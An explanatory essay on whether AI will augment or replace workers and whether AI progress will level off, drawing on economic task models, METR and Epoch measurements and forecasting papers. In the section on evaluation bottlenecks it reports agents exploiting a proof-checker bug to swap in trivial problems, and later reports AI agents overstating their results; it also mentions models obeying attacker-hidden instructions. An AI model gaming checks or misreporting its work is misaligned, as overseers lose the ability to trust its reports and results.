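Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. He also lists reasons companies might adopt them slowly or not at all, including regulation and the fear of rare disasters.

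The spread of AI agents since then supports the economic half of the essay. Even opponents of advanced AI explain it as Gwern did. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superintelligence, attributes the laboratories' interest in agents to business sense and the wishes of their users. The evidence for the half about learning is more mixed. Large language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how a tool learns. In a later note, Gwern wrote that he was struck by how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate an agent after such training. Developers then turned such models into working agents and began training them by trial and error as well, which is why there is a market for Mechanize's simulated workplaces. A good tool was therefore already close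 to being an agent, and Karnofsky's distinction between the two was less stable than he had hoped.

Agents have not replaced people entirely. Many software engineers now direct AI and check its work. Borretti argues that companies keep them only because current models cannot learn on the job, lack a lasting memory that they can update, and organise large programs badly. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a probability of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says he reached this view reluctantly. If that happens, AI development will no longer need people. Other industries may take longer to automate. Gwern, in *‘tech economics’ directory*, attributes slow automation to the fact that existing companies are built around people and must be redesigned before they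 can benefit.

Supporters of augmentation reply that strong pressure to automate does not make automation inevitable. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, calls Mechanize's view a philosophy for people who lack courage. He argues in *Technocalvinism* that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others. In a 2021 article for the IMF, Acemoglu wrote that a future centred on automation "is not preordained". He pointed to American tax policy, under which the rate on investment in software and equipment had fallen from about 15% to less than 5% in twenty years. If automation is partly a response to tax rates, legislators can change how much companies automate.

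Mechanize's historical examples also prove less than its founders think. Bell and Gray's filings suggest somebody would have patented a telephone in about 1876 even without Bell, but they give no reason to think every country had to run its telephone network the same way. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could build them. The founders also accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A twenty-year delay would matter to a mid-career worker, and would give governments time to arrange the redistribution that the welfare case depends on.

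### One person's automation, another's augmentation

Some economists who have no particular wish to see people replaced think the contrast between augmenting and replacing them is confused. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that automating a rare skill can augment everyone who lacks it. They adapt a model by Acemoglu in which a product requires two tasks, one that only some workers can do well and one that anyone can do.

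Suppose, to illustrate the model, that a skilled worker who does both tasks produces $100 of output in a shift. Two unskilled workers cannot do the difficult task well enough for a firm to hire them, so they earn $40 each elsewhere. Then AI takes over the difficult task. All three workers can now spend the whole shift on the easy one, which would double output to $200 each, but splitting the tasks wastes 40% of that. Each worker therefore produces $120. The AI costs $24 per worker, which leaves $96 for each worker's wages. The skilled worker, who could earn up to $100 before, may lose a little, while the other two more than double their pay. If every worker had been skilled to begin with, nobody would have gained. Acemoglu's version of the model assumes that they all are, which is the main reason his conclusion is gloomier.

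The economists' clearest example is London taxi drivers, most of whom studied the city's streets for three or four years to qualify. Digital maps automated navigation, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the maps also let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. AI that diagnoses illness might likewise threaten America's 760,000 doctors while allowing its 3 million registered nurses to do more. Acemoglu and his co-authors would class such tools as expertise-levelling.

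Agrawal and colleagues add that the augmentation tradition has a poor record on equality. Personal computers, which descend in part from Engelbart's work, raised the pay of educated professionals and displaced clerks and bookkeepers.

The economists' conclusion depends on the price of the AI. If its owner could charge each worker $80 a shift instead of $24, only $40 would be left for wages, which is what the unskilled workers earned before. The economists acknowledge that owners with enough market power might capture the gains this way, and leave the question open.

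Tadepalli goes further, arguing that "pro-worker" cannot describe a technology at all because demand determines how a tool affects workers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the underlying calculation. Suppose a new tool halves the labour needed for each unit of a product, and competition then halves the price. The price elasticity of demand, written *e*, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Each unit needs half as much labour, so employment is multiplied by 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 2^(*e*−1).

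| Elasticity (*e*) | Sales multiplied by | Employment multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The same tool would therefore turn 100 jobs into 141 in one industry and 71 in another. It can also add jobs to an industry at one time and cut them at another. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so employment more than tripled. Eventually most people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. The industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition explains some of the later losses.

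Tadepalli uses fertilizer as an example of a tool that seems to help workers and still eliminates jobs. It makes farm labour more productive without taking over any task, but people eat only slightly more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

He also uses the history of American bank tellers, which Oks (2026) details in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. A transaction cost 27 cents at a cash machine and $1.07 with a teller, and the average branch went from 21 tellers to 13. Banks opened many more branches because they had become cheaper to run and regulators had relaxed the rules on opening them. Banks also had tellers spend more time selling loans and credit cards. The total number of tellers did not fall for decades. Then smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch, and the number of full-time tellers dropped from 332,000 in 2010 to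 164,000 in 2022. The Richmond Fed (2025) likewise links branch closures to mobile and online banking.

Tadepalli says the iPhone certainly meets Acemoglu and his colleagues' definition of a pro-worker technology. That is doubtful, because the iPhone expanded what bank customers could do, not what tellers could. Banking apps also automated deposits and transfers that tellers used to handle. His point about patents is stronger. Acemoglu and his colleagues praise an AI tool that helps American patent examiners find earlier inventions, but concede that it will help examiners only if the patent office doesn't use the time saved to hire fewer of them. Tadepalli concludes that a government cannot certify such tools as good for workers and should concentrate on sharing the gains.

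*AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) takes the opposite view of what developers can know. It proposes that they estimate a system's effect on labour demand throughout its development and use the results to guide the design. Such estimates would be uncertain, because to apply Bessen's formula a developer would have to predict how customers respond to lower prices. But developers and funders routinely act on uncertain forecasts of demand.

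The design of a tool also matters more than the bank teller story suggests. Bessen's calculation covers technology that makes workers more productive, and he sets aside complete replacement by machines, which he considers rare. In a market with an elasticity of 1.5, a tool that halves the labour in each unit creates jobs, but one that removes all of the labour leaves no jobs in production, however much more customers buy.

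## The case that AI progress will level off

Many researchers doubt that AI will be able to do all of the work needed to make a product. Some think the idea of AI far above human intelligence is confused. Others expect each improvement to take more resources than the last, until developers run short of money, data or ideas.

### Intelligence, power and tools

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made the conceptual case in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He objected to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and AI about to climb past them. Kelly thinks minds combine many abilities in different proportions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person can do. So "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning if an AI is far ahead on some abilities and behind on others. He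 added that there is no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit, and asked why the limit should be far above human level rather than close to it.

Superintelligence is harder to define if intelligence consists of many abilities, but that doesn't limit how capable AI can become. An AI that beat the best people at every ability would be superhuman however many abilities there were.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the research agenda for collaborative AI, and Sayash Kapoor prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight institute. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and machines let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such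 tool. They therefore compare AI with people who have AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

This comparison is less informative than it looks, because a person can always pass on an AI's answer unchanged, so the pair can match the AI even if the person adds nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is roughly what happens in chess. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, because few reward superhuman speed, and they name forecasting and persuasion as two tasks in which people already perform near the limit. The conclusion that people stay necessary depends on that testable prediction, not on the definition of power.

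Their argument about limits outside the AI is stronger. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, took a few hours to learn chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let cars learn by crashing. Much of what organisations know is not written down, so AI has to learn it on the job, often separately in each organisation. New medicines and economic policies require experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers scale those up quickly. Even after a technology works, its users have to reorganise. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

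All these limits apply to speed and practical effects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so their essay does not support a ceiling on capability, although people often cite it as if it did.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the claim that superintelligence is meaningless by citing a parody that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. Size has many dimensions too, and it is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The group adds that nobody can rank Mozart against Einstein, yet Mozart was plainly smarter than a tree shrew.

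On outside limits, the group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Software took decades to learn to drive, partly because it needed far more data, and future AI may need less. The group also sees no reason for the limit of any skill to be exactly the level of the best people alive, since new champions keep beating old ones. Slow adoption in hospitals would not delay AI that improves AI, because AI companies are lightly regulated and quick to use their own models.

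This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI will level off at human ability, but a weaker one to the argument that slow experiments will limit progress. A more efficient learner might need fewer drug trials, though each trial would still last as long as the disease takes to respond to treatment.

### Why research gets harder

Another argument is that steady progress takes ever more effort. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made an early version of it in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He was responding to the prediction that an AI able to design a better AI would set off a runaway process. Chollet argued that science already improves itself in this way, because each discovery gives researchers better tools for the next. Yet he said it advances at a fairly steady pace, even though the number of scientists and their budgets grow exponentially. The essay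 is older than today's language models, but later writers have kept its main idea.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad develops the case that AI progress will level off. An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve at an accelerating rate for a long time, and Thorstad considers this a strong claim that needs strong evidence. He doubts it will happen, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and partly because one slow step can hold back a whole process.

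The best-known example of research getting harder is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Companies hired the extra researchers, so the pace continued for decades. Harder research makes progress level off only when effort stops growing as fast as the difficulty.

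AI could supply that research effort itself. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Each year, hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and software needs about a third of the previous year's computing power to get the same result. Together these give about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. If AI systems could do a researcher's work, a laboratory could run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months at that rate, whereas training 18 times as many human researchers took half a century.

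On this basis, the DeepMind report suggests that harder research may slow progress only slightly. That conclusion is hasty because, as the report acknowledges, the calculation covers only thinking, and AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

### Other bottlenecks and what might relieve them

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that might slow or stop AI progress between human level and superintelligence, along with something that could counteract each, but they do not predict a plateau. One is that research gets harder. Another is a deliberate slowdown by governments or the public, which competition between countries might override. The other five are technical or economic.

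Training data may run short because models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training them on. One estimate is that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models trained repeatedly on their own raw output stop improving and can get worse. Developers can instead have a model use extra computing power to improve its answers, then train the next model on those. AlphaZero became superhuman in much this way. Simulations and trial and error also produce new data. These remedies work less well outside fields like chess and mathematics, where a program can check which of two answers is better.

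Resources may run short as well. Ten more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply investment in AI hardware by about 9,500, which is more than the world economy could pay for. Income from AI can postpone the slowdown but not prevent it. Efficiency can keep improving for longer, although it has physical limits too. Even if investment stops growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that now costs $1 billion would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So jobs would remain under pressure even if the best models stopped improving, because employers could still get existing abilities at a tiny fraction of today's price.

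Present methods may be insufficient. According to the DeepMind report, researchers broadly agree that text prediction followed by trial and error will not produce AGI without further ingredients, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Learning from a fixed collection of data may also cause some faults, such as confident falsehoods and a tendency to obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. However, these faults have eased with each generation as developers added new components.

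AI may also depend on human abstractions. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could do if it were trained on just as much data, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. People formed such concepts by observing and testing the world over centuries, and current models inherit them. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Learning from people has clearly not confined AI to what people already know, but proving theorems about existing concepts is different from inventing a concept such as force.

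AI could get around this barrier in two ways. Millions of fast copies might achieve more together than any one of them could alone, although it is unclear how much near-identical systems gain from working together. AI could also form its own concepts from raw measurements, but it would have to test them in the physical world, so it could advance no faster than the experiments.

The last bottleneck is evaluation. Developers can only train a system towards results they can measure, and measuring becomes difficult once the system is better than its examiners. In one case study, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Developers can use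 AI to write tests and watch for cheating, or they can set open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but these goals provide little feedback, and only slowly. Evaluation seems the most serious of the five bottlenecks, because the remedies for scarce data also rely on telling good answers from bad ones.

### How an explosion becomes an S-curve

Suppose the remedies work and AI starts improving itself faster and faster. Its growth would still end somewhere, and the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how. He starts with ordinary exponential growth, in which capability *A* increases in proportion to its current level, at a rate *k*. Most such processes eventually meet some resistance that is negligible at first and grows faster than *A* does. The simplest version is the logistic equation:

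d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

While *A* is small, the bracket is very close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks to zero and the curve flattens into an S. Growth that is faster than exponential can flatten in the same way. Comparing two hypothetical plateaus, one a hundred times as high as the other, shows how little warning there is before growth slows.

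| Capability (*A*) | Growth rate if *K* = 1,000 | Growth rate if *K* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% of *k* | 99.999% of *k* |
| 10 | 99% of *k* | 99.99% of *k* |
| 100 | 90% of *k* | 99.9% of *k* |
| 500 | 50% of *k* | 99.5% of *k* |

Anyone measuring capability at 10 would have to distinguish 99% from 99.99%, and no measure of AI is nearly that precise. Data from early in the curve therefore cannot show where the plateau lies. Ord proves a related result, that whether growth becomes explosive depends on the whole relationship between capability and its rate of increase, because faster growth at one level can offset slow growth at another. Measurements over a limited range are some evidence, but they can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

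He also points to the generation time, which is how long AI takes to complete one cycle of improving its successor. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would run on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

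Infinitely many doublings would not fit into four years if the loop had a minimum length. Suppose that no doubling can take less than an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks. The first five doublings then happen on Solomonoff's schedule, and every later one takes an eighth of a year. After four years computers are 64 times as fast, and from then on growth is exponential, at eight doublings a year. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, since some loops take seconds but others, such as developing a new way to manufacture chips, take decades. He expects growth to speed up as AI takes over research, then settle at a fast exponential rate, and finally flatten.

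This offers little comfort to people who fear rapid change, because eight doublings a year is a 256-fold increase. A minimum cycle time also doesn't determine the level at which growth would stop. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments and could not predict chaotic systems, but growth might stop far below that level, at the limit of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

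### The work that people still do

Research can also stall at the tasks AI cannot do. Many models of AI progress treat researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption because it implies that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and instead applies the task model to AI research.

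Let *L* be the research that people could do by themselves, and let AI automate a share *a* of the tasks. The number *s* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At *s* = 0 it cannot make up for it at all, and Tadepalli assumes that *s* is below 1. However much computing power the AI has, research capacity cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − *s*))

With *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the limit is *L*/0.01, or 100 times what people could do alone. When *s* = 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, an average that depends mostly on the smallest values. If people divide 100 units of work equally among ten equally important tasks, output is 10. If AI then does unlimited work on nine of the tasks and people put all 100 units into the tenth, the sum of the reciprocals falls to 1/100, and output is ten divided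 by that sum, or 1,000. Output rises by a factor of ten because people concentrate on one task, and by another factor of ten because work on the other nine is unlimited.

Getting close to this limit takes a lot of AI labour. In Tadepalli's equations, AI labour worth 81 times the human workforce would raise capacity to 50 times *L*, and ten times that much would raise it only to about 91 times *L*.

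The limit also moves. It depends steeply on the share of tasks automated and on *s*, for which Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61.

| Share automated (*a*) | Limit if *s* = 0 | Limit if *s* = 0.5 | Limit if *s* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × *L* | 4 × *L* | about 6 × *L* |
| 90% | 10 × *L* | 100 × *L* | about 370 × *L* |
| 99% | 100 × *L* | 10,000 × *L* | about 134,000 × *L* |

Human bottlenecks therefore limit the speed of research only as long as automation stays at its current level. They are a strong reason to expect a plateau if AI remains unable to do some tasks indefinitely, but a weak one if the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking.

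Tadepalli then asks whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration without more computing power or people. For that to happen, each doubling of past research effort would have to more than double both the limit above and the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of computing power. His main estimates are 3.45 doublings for the limit and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely than people to be the bottleneck. The ranges are wide, and both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, which he warns is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and never lets AI fully automate research.

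### What current measurements show

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Tadepalli notes that on METR's earlier set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 and every 131 days from 2023. Doubling times have been getting shorter, when they should be getting longer if progress were approaching a plateau.

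Ord argues against reading too much into this. A time horizon resembles the average time between failures, so it would become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Models did much worse on tasks METR set that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these results do not yet show a plateau.

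The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to devise a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and another achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

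At Anthropic, however, AI already seems to be speeding up research. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

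Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the estimate, if correct, is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out the benefit of extra AI labour. He thinks the shortage could still begin to matter later, which he always considered more plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

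The gap between checkable work and judgement matters a great deal for Tadepalli's formula. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. One doubling would raise the automated share from 90% to about 96% and, with *s* = 0.5, raise the limit from 100 to about 600 times human capacity. But this assumes that research tasks differ only in length. If choosing a promising research direction is difficult for AI for reasons unrelated to how long it takes, the time horizon could keep doubling while the automated share stopped rising.

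### What levelling off would look like

A flat score on one test would not show that AI progress was levelling off, because a model that already answers every question correctly cannot score higher. Slower progress across the industry would not show it either if companies had cut their spending. The slowdown would then be evidence of a limit on resources, and progress might pick up again if spending recovered.

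The evidence would be more convincing if the doubling time lengthened over several generations of models, on tests with room for higher scores, while effective compute kept growing tenfold a year. If METR's figure went from 3.6 months to seven and then fourteen under those conditions, present methods would clearly be yielding less. The height of the plateau would still be uncertain. In the logistic equation, capability has reached half its final level when its growth rate has fallen to half the original rate, but nobody knows whether AI follows that equation, and a new method could start another curve.

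If AI progress levelled off only in judgement, time horizons on checkable tasks would keep lengthening, while the quality of AI-designed evaluations and newly invented training methods would stay flat from one generation of models to the next. Researchers cannot yet tell whether this is happening, because Epoch AI has tested models against only one human invention and METR's judgement tasks are new. If the next few generations matched several inventions they had never seen, and METR's staff began using AI-designed evaluations, the best current evidence for a plateau would no longer hold.

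## The case for not assuming a ceiling

People who reject the idea of a ceiling often forecast that AI will go far beyond human ability and also advise against relying on it to stop short of that. The advice needs much less evidence than the forecast, because a government that thinks superintelligence unlikely can still want laws that would work if it arrived.

### Why AI is unlikely to stop at human level

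Human intelligence is partly the product of constraints that computers don't share. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gives the birth canal as an example. A much wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk upright, so its width limited how large human brains could become. Signals also take longer to cross a large brain. An elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Distance delays signals in a data centre too, but engineers can often add computing power by connecting more chips.

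If human ability were a natural barrier, AI progress should slow down near it. MIRI points out that Go programs took only about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Chess programs took longer to pull ahead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but three matches between people and programs in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws, and programs won decisively only in 2005 and 2006. Progress did not stop at human level in either game. However, both games give a program a clear result to learn from, which much human work does not.

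Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power. AI can take in several books in seconds. It can think faster, or pursue more lines of thought in parallel. It can hold far more in working memory, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet. It can move from one computer to another, perhaps while still running. Developers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. The copies can share experience by replaying each other's records or by averaging the adjustments each makes while learning.

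Copying probably matters most for employment, because a company with one AI system that could do a radiologist's whole job could run a thousand copies and switch them off when demand fell. Given these advantages, the DeepMind report argues that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. The report sets a much higher threshold for superintelligence, which would require a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

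Digital minds also have disadvantages. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and records of another system's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has been good for human thought. People can say only a small fraction of what they think, so they have to form simplified models of the world and each other. AI systems that exchange data very quickly may not need such abstractions and so might never form them. Models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but the DeepMind report leaves open whether that is enough.

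Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the strongest version of the forecast. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, their online supplement to the book, answers "Very smart." They start from the speed of transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Even if a transistor had to switch 1,000 times in a row to do the work of one firing, at a billion switches a second it could do the work of a million firings, 10,000 times as many as a neuron. A mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human's would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

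Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not a prediction. They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, because scientists disagree about how much that is. They add that AI could think better as well as faster, and that even a small intellectual advantage can be decisive, as it was for the Spanish conquistadors. But the conquistadors also had help from local allies and European diseases, which weakens the example.

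Even Yudkowsky accepts that there are theoretical upper bounds on how quickly anything can learn, though he writes in *AGI Ruin* that they "seem very high". For example, one bit of information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability, so a learner choosing among a million equally likely explanations needs at least 20 yes-or-no observations. Yudkowsky expects AI to need far less evidence than people do, though never less than that minimum.

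These arguments make it hard to believe that AI would stop at exactly the level of the best people. They give less reason to expect that it will surpass people at everything, because speed and copying mainly multiply what a system can already do. A thousand copies of a model that cannot recognise a promising research question may be no better at it than one. If AI remains unable to do some tasks, the human bottleneck in Tadepalli's formula still applies, however fast the AI does the rest.

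### Why planners might leave the limit open

The advice doesn't depend on winning that argument. When Conn asked researchers about the Asilomar principle on upper limits, they broadly agreed with it, but for different reasons. Stefano Ermon, then an assistant professor at Stanford, said that people a hundred years ago would have struggled to imagine today's world, so it is better to "play it safe". But a poor record of prediction is a reason for uncertainty in both directions, and doesn't show which assumption is safe.

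Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought AI safety researchers should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do by default, and assume that AI will become "maximally capable". He wrote, "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." This is usually true in cryptography, because a longer key takes little extra computation. Preparing for extremely capable AI could mean giving up much more, for instance if a government banned useful systems, so the comparison works best for precautions with few downsides.

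Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies risks from future technologies, develops the idea in *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*. He recommends designing for the most awkward possibility rather than the most reassuring one, just as someone testing a new explosive should stand as far away as possible. Sandberg argues that when the concern is safety, the awkward possibility is that AI succeeds radically and soon, whereas engineers usually think it cautious to assume that things won't work.

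He accepts that wild dreams about AI have rarely come true, but thinks the size of the possible loss matters more than its probability. Homeowners have good reason to buy insurance and a fire alarm even though most houses don't burn down on any given day. People can ignore a risk if they have good grounds for thinking it very unlikely, but not just because they are uncertain about it.

Sandberg also warns against assuming that the limits are very high. Perhaps no problem-solving system can keep more than seven things in mind at once, or perhaps manipulating people is too difficult even for a very intelligent machine. He concludes that nobody should count on superintelligent AI to solve problems, such as monitoring another AI system. The cautious assumption therefore depends on the decision. A security team should assume that a hostile AI is very capable and that its own AI monitor is not.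 A health service that stopped training radiologists because it expected AI to replace them would be short of radiologists if AI levelled off.

Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, supported the principle because he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". He described intelligence as the ability to process information, predict the future and adapt to it, and thought machines could well do all of this. Because Banavar wanted to avoid holding back progress and Yampolskiy wanted people to prepare for danger, the two could agree on the principle and still disagree about laws restricting AI.

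Dan Weld, a professor at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle as a scientist, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger and would distract people from nearer and probably bigger problems. He was more worried about job losses, terrorists using AI to kill people, and the need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income.

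The principle gives no date and doesn't mention superintelligence. Sandberg's examples of what powerful AI could do include large-scale automated identity theft and hedge funds that outsmart human traders, which are much closer to Weld's concerns than to science fiction. Weld's priorities also depend on how capable AI becomes, since a government that assumes AI will soon stop improving will prepare for too few job losses. But he had a point that researchers and legislators who spend time on superintelligence have less time for other problems.

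### Three limits and what became of them

The history of AI provides a test of Ermon's argument, because experts have been announcing limits since the field began. One of the earliest concerned translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader immediately knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

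The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a reader could determine any word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only of readers who already knew about the world. A computer would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not contain everything people know, because they infer so much. Anyone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Because he believed in a ceiling, Bar-Hillel recommended a form of augmentation in which machines would do part of the work and human editors would correct it.

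Bar-Hillel at first ruled out full automation of translation only for "the foreseeable future", but Bar-Hillel (1962) said it seemed quite certain that the quality of machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". For decades, events supported him. In 1966 an advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the American government cancelled its funding for the research, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*.

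Today's language models easily interpret the sentence about the pen and new sentences like it. Training on much of the internet gave them something close to the encyclopedia and the ability to make many of the inferences. Bar-Hillel was right about what good translation requires, but because nobody had a serious proposal for giving a machine this knowledge, he wrongly concluded that nobody ever would.

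*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) extended the argument to most of intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He thought computers could handle simple associations, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal systems, such as noughts and crosses. He expected only slight progress in complex formal systems, such as chess and Go. He called everyday activities that depend on context, including the use of language, "totally intractable".

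His main reason was that a program cannot tell which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the race might depend on something nobody would think to list, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their awareness and notice when one matters. A program that checked every possible fact would never finish, and one that ignored some facts in advance would sometimes miss the decisive one. Chess raised a similar problem. A player needs to assess the whole position to know whether a piece is in danger, but that assessment depends partly on which other pieces are in danger.

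Dreyfus had evidence for his doubts. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten a well-known chess program in 35 moves, and he thought the slowdown in several areas of AI suggested that "the boundary may be near". But faster computers that searched far more moves eventually won at chess, and neural networks that learn from examples later mastered Go and language. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a philosophy paper in Dreyfus's tradition, accepts that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, appear to have solved the practical problem of relevance. It still objects that they calculate what is relevant without caring about it, but this lack of caring does not by itself limit what they can do.

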